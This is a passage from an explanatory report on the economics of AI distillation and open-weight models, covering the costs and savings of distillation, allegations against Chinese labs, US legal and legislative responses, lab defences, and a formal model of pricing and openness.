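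where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. A developer that has only the teacher's text minimises

**text-only loss = –log q(the token the teacher wrote)**

If the teacher wrote "delayed", the student can't tell from that example that "late" would also have been fine. Over many repetitions the teacher would write each word in proportion to its probability, so the student can learn the same probabilities from text alone, but it needs more examples.

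Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The owner of a closed model can withhold them, and *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds no evidence that outsiders have obtained them in full. Distilling a closed model therefore usually means training on the text it produces. A developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning.

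### Permitted and prohibited uses

Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They also use distillation within a single project. Interconnects reports that the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 was made by first training specialist versions with reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one model.

Training on an open-weight model's answers is usually allowed too, under licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, as Lambert notes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects).

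Closed labs generally forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing language models, but Lambert says they have rarely enforced this. Ai2 trained its Olmo models partly on outputs from closed models, and Lambert, who has worked on Olmo, thinks most startups and smaller research groups have done something similar. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

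It is not always clear what counts as distillation, or whether a lab's terms allow it. A customer-service company that buys replies from a lab collects thousands of prompts and answers. Whether it may fine-tune a small model on them depends on the wording of the lab's terms and on whether a support model competes with the lab. Lambert gives a harder case, in which a developer uses GPT to make training data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, runs the program on a large number of documents, and trains a new model on the result. It is hard to say whether that model has been distilled from GPT.

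### What it saves

The clearest public measurements come from open models. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on outputs from its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition problems, and on GPQA, the science test. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
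| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student has about one twenty-fifth as many active parameters as R1 but solves 84% of the MATH problems. On GPQA, which has four options per question, it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation accounts for only part of these scores, because the Qwen models, whose training Alibaba paid for, could already solve some of the problems.

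Epoch AI estimated that, without distillation, a model would need several times more pretraining to reach the same score on GPQA and at least a hundred times more on MATH. The gap suggests that the saving depends heavily on the test, so Epoch AI also looked at broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

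The tokens needed for distillation are cheap. Epoch AI found that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At OpenAI's price of $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4 billion would cost $120,000 and 100 billion would cost $3 million. The larger sum is about 2% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the year to September 2025.

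A company that distils another lab's model both buys an input and borrows an idea, so distillation doesn't fit easily into Griliches's distinction between the two. The company pays for the tokens, perhaps at a price that gives the lab a normal margin. But the lab set that price for customers who would use each answer once, and the distilling company uses the answers to replace some of its own research.

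### What the student still has to learn

Small student models lose much of their teacher's ability, as the table shows, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers targeted than on other work. OpenAI's small models are often weak at recalling facts, as one would expect, since a million worked examples can teach a way of reasoning but cover few of the facts a large model learns in pretraining.

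The student model also needs its own reinforcement learning. A teacher's solution shows one correct way to solve a problem. If the student makes a mistake partway through, it may face a situation the teacher's examples don't cover, and it learns to recover through trial and error. Developers have to build the practice tasks and pay for the attempts.

Lambert describes distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, as the start of a long process. For recent Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, that process included generating and filtering more data, then extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams had trouble switching to stronger ones. He expects distillation to help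 most when a lab enters a field where others are far ahead, as American labs are on one physics benchmark.

### The allegations against Chinese labs

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It later made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, covers the accusations against all four companies.

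| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, graded answers, replies on politically sensitive topics that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, operating a computer, image understanding |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

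Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched named staff at the labs. It also caught the MiniMax campaign in progress. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. SCSP warns that outsiders have not verified any of the counts.

Google also reported a single campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). In April, Axios reported a White House warning about such campaigns (*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company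 of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

The strongest version came in September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies name StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four companies in the table, and say the Chinese government probably knew about it. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

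Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out in August 2025 or later. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models, but the distillation dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows distillation.

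The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China similarly found in their 2026 report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees drew partly on the agencies' advisory, so their finding does not independently confirm it.

If the accusations are right, some American companies have benefited indirectly from American labs' research. The agencies say Alibaba used outputs from Claude and GPT-5 to improve, among other things, how its models handle customer-service conversations. That may have helped Airbnb, which uses Qwen to talk to its guests, and Cursor may have gained in the same way from Moonshot's Kimi. Neither company did anything wrong, and nobody has shown how much of Qwen's or Kimi's ability came from Claude. But any part that did was a spillover that Anthropic's investors and customers paid for.

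### How much the copying explains

In July, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) defended the accused companies, saying that the American claims lacked any factual basis, pointing to capabilities in which Chinese models lead, and saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September it called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to CTILS's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, and the Associated Press (2026) reported that it threatened countermeasures. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes that the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that everybody does it.

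Independent researchers mostly accept that the copying happened but doubt that it explains so much of Chinese labs' progress. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) attributes R1's gain in efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and thinks that stopping distillation would slow Chinese labs but not halt them. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet makes some of China's strongest models.

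A rough calculation supports Sokhansanj. If MiniMax got 100 billion tokens from 13 million exchanges, each exchange averaged about 7,700 tokens. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced less than 1.2 billion tokens, under a third of what Epoch AI says is enough to distil R1. MiniMax's 100 billion tokens would have been more than enough. But DeepSeek may have collected much more from OpenAI, and Anthropic may have missed some of DeepSeek's accounts.

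The sharpest disagreement is over Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect because it arrived too late in K3's development. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data but it made little difference. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which suggests that Claude's text got into their training but doesn't show how much it helped. A good test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher model's answers, but only the labs could do that.

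Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said that American labs were six to nine months ahead of Chinese labs and could have been a year to 18 months ahead without distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Distillation would then have brought Chinese labs three to 12 months closer. Chhabra's company was asking for tighter controls on China, and the article gives no method for the estimate. Still, a gain of a few months fits better with Epoch AI's several-fold saving than with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions but concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any one lab.

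### Whether it is illegal

Sokhansanj argues that existing American property law mostly doesn't cover distillation, though politicians often call it theft. The distiller never copies the model's code, and American copyright law doesn't treat an AI system as an author, so a lab would struggle to claim its model's answers as its own work. Patent law doesn't cover distillation either, because training on a model's answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method.

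Trade secret law comes closer to covering distillation, but a company must make reasonable efforts to keep a trade secret confidential, and a lab shows its model's ordinary answers to anyone with an account. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of publicly available insurance quotes, but the copier had allegedly taken much of a private database. A lab would have a stronger claim if a distiller obtained its model's hidden reasoning in full.

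That leaves the contract and the way the distiller got access. Breaking a lab's terms of service can breach a contract, but since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling it has not generally been enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. Using false identities to regain access after a lab has cut it off could violate the Act. On this view, the most likely offence is fraud in getting access, and a distiller that uses an honest account may only have broken a contract.

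American labs are in an awkward position here. Media organisations and artists are suing them for training on work without permission or payment (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Proposed laws

The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in April. It would punish a "model extraction attack", meaning extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, if the distiller also got round access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broke terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. Training that complies with the owner's terms doesn't count.

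Under the third condition, whether the government can punish a company would depend partly on a lab's terms of service. But the bill covers only foreign companies. If a French startup trained a model on Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms, the United States could sanction it, while an American startup that did the same would face at most a lawsuit.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to identify the foreign companies responsible, and would publish their names. Officials would then decide whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named organisations. The president could also freeze their American assets. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It had not become law by mid-November,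 when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it to give American labs more time to develop AI safely. Hansen describes distillation itself as something companies do with false accounts. Lambert worries about this confusion and fears that careless laws would hurt American academics and small companies that use distillation openly.

A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidance for labs. Its sponsor, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind "for 5 to 10% of the spend". Epoch AI thinks distillation alone can't save that much, though rivals also save by copying published research.

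### How labs defend themselves

Anthropic looks for patterns in its traffic, such as thousands of similar prompts targeting one narrow skill. It has tightened checks on the kinds of account that distillers most often abused, and shares warning signs with other labs and cloud companies. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing on the order of millions of accounts a week. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also stopped users from altering a conversation's history in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning. The labs can't share everything they know, because they compete and their lawyers worry about antitrust law.

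The three agencies also advise labs to change their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the answers make worse training data. This could work well against distillers, but a company testing its support software may also send thousands of similar prompts. If a lab mistook it for a distiller, the company would unknowingly pay full price for worse answers.

No defence can be complete while labs sell their models to the public, because anyone who buys answers can save them as training data. Kevin Xu, an investor whom Lambert quotes in Interconnects, thinks blocking distillation could backfire, because labs that depend on it may never learn to take the lead, and cutting them off would force them to. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity gives some support to the claim that dependent labs may not learn to lead. But MiniMax's and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments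 suggests they were already learning a good deal for themselves.

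## Why a company releases a model it paid to build

Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Nvidia let anyone download whole models for free, while Anthropic closes accounts to stop other developers from training on Claude's answers. A company that releases a model usually gives up most of the fees that could have repaid the research, so it must expect to earn the money in some other way, unless somebody else is covering its losses.

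### Selling what people need to run the model

Some companies sell something that people need in order to use a model, so they earn more when the model is cheap. Gee (2026), in *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, calls this "layer defense" and traces it to Intel in 1995. Intel wanted computers to be cheaper so that people would buy more of them. But it made about 85% of the processors, so cutting processor prices would have cost it money on nearly every computer sold. Instead it began making motherboards, took about 15% of that market, and forced other manufacturers to match its low prices. Google later gave away its phone operating system, Android, after Apple's iPhone came between Google and its users and Google had to pay to be the iPhone's default search engine.

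Nvidia sells chips, and Gee reports that it has committed $26 billion to training open-weight models. In the earlier example, a lab charged $3 for a unit that cost $1 to serve. If an equally good free model brings the price down to $1.10, customers can buy nearly three times as many units with the same money, and every unit needs chip time. Nvidia also has reason to worry that a few labs could grow large enough to demand cheaper chips.

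The plan works only if people use more computing overall. Open models have been cheap mainly because they take less computing to run. If a customer switches to a model that needs a fifth as much, the customer has to use it more than five times as much before Nvidia sells them any more chips.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Alibaba as its main example of a company that profits from a model it gives away. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence, and its cloud service charges customers to fine-tune and run it. IBM does much the same with its Granite models. But other companies own servers too, so Alibaba's cloud business gives it only a small advantage. Airbnb, for instance, runs Qwen on an American provider's machines.

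### Winning developers, recruits and investors

A new lab also needs publicity. Luong argues that widely downloaded models have helped young Chinese labs attract staff, capital and customers. MiniMax raised $619 million when it went public in January 2026, more than four times what it had spent on research compute in the year to September 2025, and its share price doubled on the first day. It is unclear how much releasing weights contributed, since investors were also buying a company with popular video models. Moonshot clearly values the publicity, because its licence requires the largest products built on Kimi K2.5 to display that name.

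Popular models can also become standards. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen in August 2026, up from about 100,000 in March. Engineers who have adapted one Qwen model already have the tools and habits to adapt the next. According to Jamison and Yu, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta released its Llama models mainly to gain market share and build a community of developers around them, although Meta has since changed course.

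When a released model becomes a standard, competitors benefit too. DeepSeek built one of its distilled models on Qwen2.5, and Xu and colleagues note that the same free fine-tuning software works with both. A company already set up to train Qwen models could therefore try DeepSeek's model with much less work.

### The Chinese government's part

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China describe the release of Chinese models as a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent on them. They cite an order from China's State Council, its cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees add that leading developers are making heavy losses, and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised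 computing help them bear these losses. They compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread through small American networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove it.

If the committees are right about the money, Chinese taxpayers pay part of the research cost of models that Airbnb and DoorDash use without paying the developers. That is a subsidy in the strict sense, though the American labs don't provide it.

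Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and that the government subsidises customers' use of models and sometimes buys licences outright. The electricity offers may have had little effect, since data centres in those regions were only 20–30% full. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 to 337, while the number in the United States rose from 213 to 622. State support grew over the same years, but so did the whole industry.

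Luong leaves open whether China chose to release models openly or was pushed into it by a shortage of advanced chips. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, finds that many kinds of organisation produce these models, with different plans for making money that may not work. A lab that is behind the frontier, short of chips and hard for foreign customers to trust with their data has good reasons to publish weights without any instruction from Beijing. The government can encourage this for its own reasons, so evidence of state support doesn't show why a particular lab releases its models.

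The committees also say that the "monetization phase has begun". They cite licences that now require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Either measure would hurt American companies only when they want a newer model.

### What users don't send back

Lambert points out that people who download a model rarely send improvements back, whereas users of open-source software often do. A company that fixes a bug in PyTorch has reason to get the fix into the public version, because otherwise it must reapply it after each update.

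Improvements to a model are harder to share than improvements to code. Fine-tuning changes many parameters at once to suit one company's work, and the developer can't simply copy those changes into the public model. The valuable part is often the company's private data, which it doesn't want to share. Developers also replace their models quickly, so an improvement to last year's model may be useless for this year's.

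Cursor did not release the model it built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot got publicity, possibly some money, and a technical report on Cursor's methods that any other lab could also read. Alibaba gets nothing back from Airbnb's customised versions of its Qwen models, not even a record of what guests ask.

A company that releases a model gains more from what other developers build on it. Luong found that developers uploaded to Hugging Face models derived from Chinese ones at nearly twice the rate of those derived from American ones. In late 2025 the most downloaded model there was a video-captioning program that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had made by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba can study such work, but it still has to pay to develop the next Qwen itself.

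### A model of price and openness

The motives so far explain why a company might give a model away, but not how open the model should be or what the company should charge for related services. Xu and colleagues study both choices together in the November 2026 version of their paper. Their economic model has an established developer, a downstream company that builds an app, and a rival developer that arrives later. It covers two periods, which can be thought of as this year and next year.

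This year the developer sets a high or low fee for each unit of use and decides how open to be. The downstream company then chooses how much work to put into adapting the model, and a better app gets more use. Next year the rival offers its own model at the low fee, and the downstream company chooses between the two models.

Openness here covers anything that makes a model easier to adapt, including documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. With adaptation costs scaled to 1,

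**cost of adapting this year = quality² / (1 + openness)**

More openness therefore leads to a better app and more use, which brings in more fees. But much of what the developer publishes also helps people adapt other models. Next year the costs are

**with the rival = quality² / [(1 + this year's openness) × (1 + rival's openness)]**

**with the same developer = quality² / [(1 + k × this year's use) × (1 + next year's openness)]**

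The number k measures how much the downstream company's experience with a model reduces the cost of adapting that developer's next one. Its engineers have learned where the model fails, which instructions work and how to test it, and in the basic version none of this helps with the rival's model. Nothing happens after next year, so by then both developers are as open as possible, and competition holds both to the low fee. The comparison comes down to one condition. The downstream company stays if

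**k × this year's use ≥ this year's openness**

A low fee this year increases use, which helps the developer keep its customer. Openness also increases use, but it helps the rival more than the developer, so the developer can only be so open before it loses the customer.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The developer has three plans worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, be fully open, and accept that the customer will leave next year.
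- **Defend:** charge the high fee and restrict openness just enough to keep the customer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, which builds up more experience, and be as open as possible without losing the customer.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, put into dollars, the app earns $5 per unit of use, the developer's fee is $2.50 or $0.50, and openness runs from 0 to 1.5. Their formulas then give these profits for the developer over the two years:

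| Value of experience (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **$7.81** | $6.79 | $5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | $7.81 | **$7.92** | $7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | $7.81 | $8.64 | **$9.00** | 1.29 |

When k is 0.10, experience matters little, and the developer would have to be very secretive to keep the customer. It earns more by being fully open, selling 3.125 units at $2.50 and letting the customer leave.

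At 0.20, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile. The developer cuts openness from 1.5 to 0.33, so it sells only 1.67 units this year, for $4.17. Next year it sells 7.5 units at $0.50 each, for $3.75, and the total is slightly higher than under Harvest.

At 0.25, each unit of use ties the customer in more firmly, so the developer profits from encouraging heavy use. It drops its fee to $0.50 and sells 5.14 units this year and 12.86 next year. The customer gains so much experience with the model that the developer can publish nearly everything without losing them. Openness therefore falls and then rises as experience matters more. An outsider who saw a developer become less open couldn't tell from that alone whether customers had become easier or harder to keep.

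### When a rule requires full openness

Existing laws don't require full openness. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the transparency of frontier models, require developers to provide particular documents, some of them only to regulators. Xu and colleagues use a rule requiring full openness as an extreme case to see how a developer would respond.

A developer that would have chosen Harvest is already fully open, so nothing changes. One that would have chosen Defend becomes more open and keeps the same fee, which makes the app better in both years. The problem is a developer that would have chosen Dominate. It would have charged a low fee to keep the customer, but full openness makes the customer certain to leave, so it charges the high fee instead.

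If k is 0.26 in the same example, the rule raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5, but the fee rises from $0.50 to $2.50 and this year's use falls from 5.4 units to 3.1. Welfare, the sum of everyone's profits and the benefit to the app's users, falls by 13 points this year. Next year it rises by 8.4, because the rival's model has become easier to adapt. The net loss is about 3% of the total, and Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap.

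In this example, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the model covers. At 0.25 the rule produces the same jump in the fee, but welfare rises because next year's gain is larger than this year's loss.

The trap also disappears if the downstream company can use its experience with one model to adapt another. Xu and colleagues give this transferable experience its own coefficient, like k, and find that in the same example a value above about 0.005 removes the trap, so the trap requires nearly complete lock-in. In a variant with a slightly lower high fee, adding a computing cost of $0.25 per unit also turned the loss into a gain. A rule can also raise welfare by allowing a rival to enter a market it would otherwise have stayed out of.

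### Subsidies and mergers

A government might try to help downstream companies by paying part of their fees. Suppose it pays $0.50 per unit and the developer's low fee is $0.80, as in Xu and colleagues' example. With k at 0.185 and no subsidy, the developer picks Dominate and charges the low fee. The subsidy increases use at any given fee, so a high fee now earns more, and the developer switches to Defend and charges $2.50. The downstream company then pays $2.00 after the subsidy, two and a half times as much as before.

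Openness also falls, from 0.64 to 0.38, and this year's use falls from 3.4 units to 2.1. Next year the company pays only $0.30 per unit after the subsidy, but it has less experience to build on and still uses the model less than it would have without any subsidy.

This result also holds only in a narrow range of k, from about 0.180 to 0.187. When k is between 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy moves the developer from Defend to Harvest, and both developers, the downstream company and its users all gain, before counting government spending. At all other values of k, the developer keeps its plan and the subsidy only increases use. The example is a reason to watch fees after a subsidy starts, but only a weak reason to expect them to rise.

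A merger between the developer and the downstream company removes the fee between them, so the app gets more work and more use. In the basic version, however, the merged company must use its own model in both years. In the earlier example with k at 0.10, the two would earn $43.4 separately and $41.0 together, because the merged company could not use a rival's model that was cheaper to adapt. With k at 0.20, they would earn $26.9 separately and $50.8 together.

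Xu and colleagues also find that a merged company serves its users better if it can still use the rival's model when that is worthwhile. Intercom works this way without a merger. It trains its own model for Fin but plans to keep changing the base model it builds on.

### Who gets the benefit of experience

In Xu and colleagues' model, the downstream company keeps what it learns, and the developer benefits only because the company finds it costly to leave. Jamison and Yu assume instead that knowledge flows back to the developer. More openness brings in more downstream developers, whose data, applications and habits of use help the original developer build a better model, which then attracts more downstream developers.

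They estimated this with data on models from Hugging Face and found that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that owners must expect large benefits later. But they calculated those later benefits by assuming that owners chose openness sensibly and working out what would have made the choice worthwhile. Extra chip sales, easier recruiting or state support could also explain the difference. Lambert's point about missing feedback makes their own explanation doubtful for companies like Airbnb, which publish nothing that Alibaba can learn from. Their explanation is more plausible for the thousands of developers who upload their versions.

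Jamison and Yu describe another formal model, by Leisten, in which giving an AI model away pays if services such as hosting are profitable enough, as Alibaba hopes they will be. They also cite Habibi's evidence that owners have less reason to release a model as its quality nears the frontier, which fits with the most capable labs keeping their best models closed.

Qiu and colleagues (2025), whose work Xu and colleagues discuss, include a regulator in their economic model. The regulator decides what counts as open source and sets the penalties, which affects what a general developer releases and how much fine-tuning a specialist does.

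### How the assumptions compare with what companies do

Experience with a developer's models ties customers to that developer less firmly than the Dominate plan requires. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that Flo Crivello's company Lindy was spending more on Anthropic's models than on payroll, and moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek-V4 because that model was about ten times cheaper. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash expected trouble replacing one deeply embedded model, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately. Fin switched from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's and then to Intercom's own.

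However, Xu and colleagues cite a survey of 100 chief information officers in which companies' investments in instructions, safeguards and agents made switching models more expensive. They also cite research showing that rewording an instruction can change which model does best on a test. The costs of switching seem modest, and a tenfold price difference can easily outweigh them.

Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how much experience with one model transfers to a rival's. Researchers would randomly give engineering teams different amounts of practice with one model, then record what it cost each team to adapt either that model or the rival's to a new task. The savings from practice on the rival's model would measure the transfer, but nobody has yet reported running the experiment.

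The model also assumes that the downstream company uses one AI model at a time and ignores next year when deciding how much work to do. AT&T and DoorDash already use several models at once. Companies that plan for switching in this way build up more transferable experience, which works against the openness trap.

Xu and colleagues' most important assumption for open weights is that the developer controls the fee however open it is. They deliberately leave out other hosts and companies that run models themselves. This suits a closed lab that publishes better documentation and tools, or a customer that wants Alibaba's own service. But once a developer publishes its weights, nobody has to pay it $2.50 for something that other hosts sell for little more than the cost of running it. A rule requiring developers to publish weights would therefore probably push fees down, and the price jump that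 causes the openness trap would not happen.

Such a rule could do more damage than the model accounts for, because the developers in it have already trained their AI models and spend nothing on research. They lose a customer but never have to decide whether to train another AI model. A real developer that could no longer charge more than the running cost would have to pay for R another way, as Nvidia and Alibaba try to do, or stop training new models.

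## How labs restrict sharing and compete with their customers

A developer that earns nothing from its published weights can stop publishing them, and several labs have. They have also published less about their research, limited who may use their models, and started selling products that compete with their customers'. Some of these steps have almost no effect on most downstream companies, while others take away paid access to the models their products depend on.

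### Publishing less

In 2017 Google's researchers published almost everything that another team needed to rebuild the Transformer. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed some criteria and added companies in between.

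Anthropic recently gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, unusual access to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It explained that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

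METR could still publish its main conclusions, so other labs now know that AI can speed up research this much. That knowledge is useful by itself, as with Arrow's heat-resistant metal, but those labs have to pay for their own experiments to find out how Anthropic did it.

Most product companies lose very little when labs publish less, because they never used the papers. A company like Intercom, which trains its own models, loses methods it could have copied. The other companies would have fewer suppliers to choose from later if secrecy left fewer developers able to build a good model.

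Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a lab's safety claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of a report that Anthropic published in August with redactions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version can't weigh most of the evidence.

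### Withholding weights

Product companies lose more when a developer stops releasing weights, because free weights allowed Intercom to drop its supplier and Airbnb to avoid paying one. Meta was once the best-known American company giving away its weights. It released the first Llama model in February 2023, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open source was necessary for a good future with AI.

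Some of Mark Zuckerberg's reasons for favouring open source were commercial. *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source* (2024) includes his claim that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines for about half the cost of a closed model such as GPT-4o. He also complained that Apple's fees and rules had limited what Meta could build on iPhones, and he did not want the same to happen with AI. Time reported that Meta's open-source strategy put financial pressure on its competitors.

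By 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was more guarded about open-sourcing Meta's models, saying the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). On April 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. It ran in Meta's own apps, and only selected partners could try the API (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Outside developers therefore had less access to it than to the paid models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

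The timing suggests that money mattered as much as caution in Meta's decision not to release Muse Spark openly. Reviewers had panned Llama 4, the open model that Meta released in April 2025. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive to run a new AI unit. Muse Spark, the unit's first model, scored 89.5% on a version of the GPQA science test, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That was close enough to the leading models to make it worth keeping private, which fits Habibi's evidence that owners have less reason to release a model as its quality nears the frontier.

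Companies that used Llama kept the versions they had downloaded but did not get the later ones they had expected. They had plenty of alternatives. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* (2026) lists recent models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and the French lab Mistral under the Apache 2.0 licence, and one from Zhipu under MIT. When one developer stops releasing weights, downstream companies lose only the difference between its next model and the best one that another developer still releases. They would lose much more if several developers stopped at the same time.

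Alibaba has kept some models closed for longer than Meta has. In 2025 it sold its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only as a service, while it released smaller Qwen models for download. Customers with difficult work pay for the large models, which helps fund the research. Many of those who use the free models for easier work would never have paid much.

### Limiting who may use a model

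A company that can't download a model can usually still buy access to it, but a lab or a government can restrict access too. In June 2026, Anthropic's newest models were Claude Fable 5, which it offered to the public, and the more capable Mythos 5, which it limited to a smaller group of approved customers.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government withdrew the order about three weeks later and had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export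 controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

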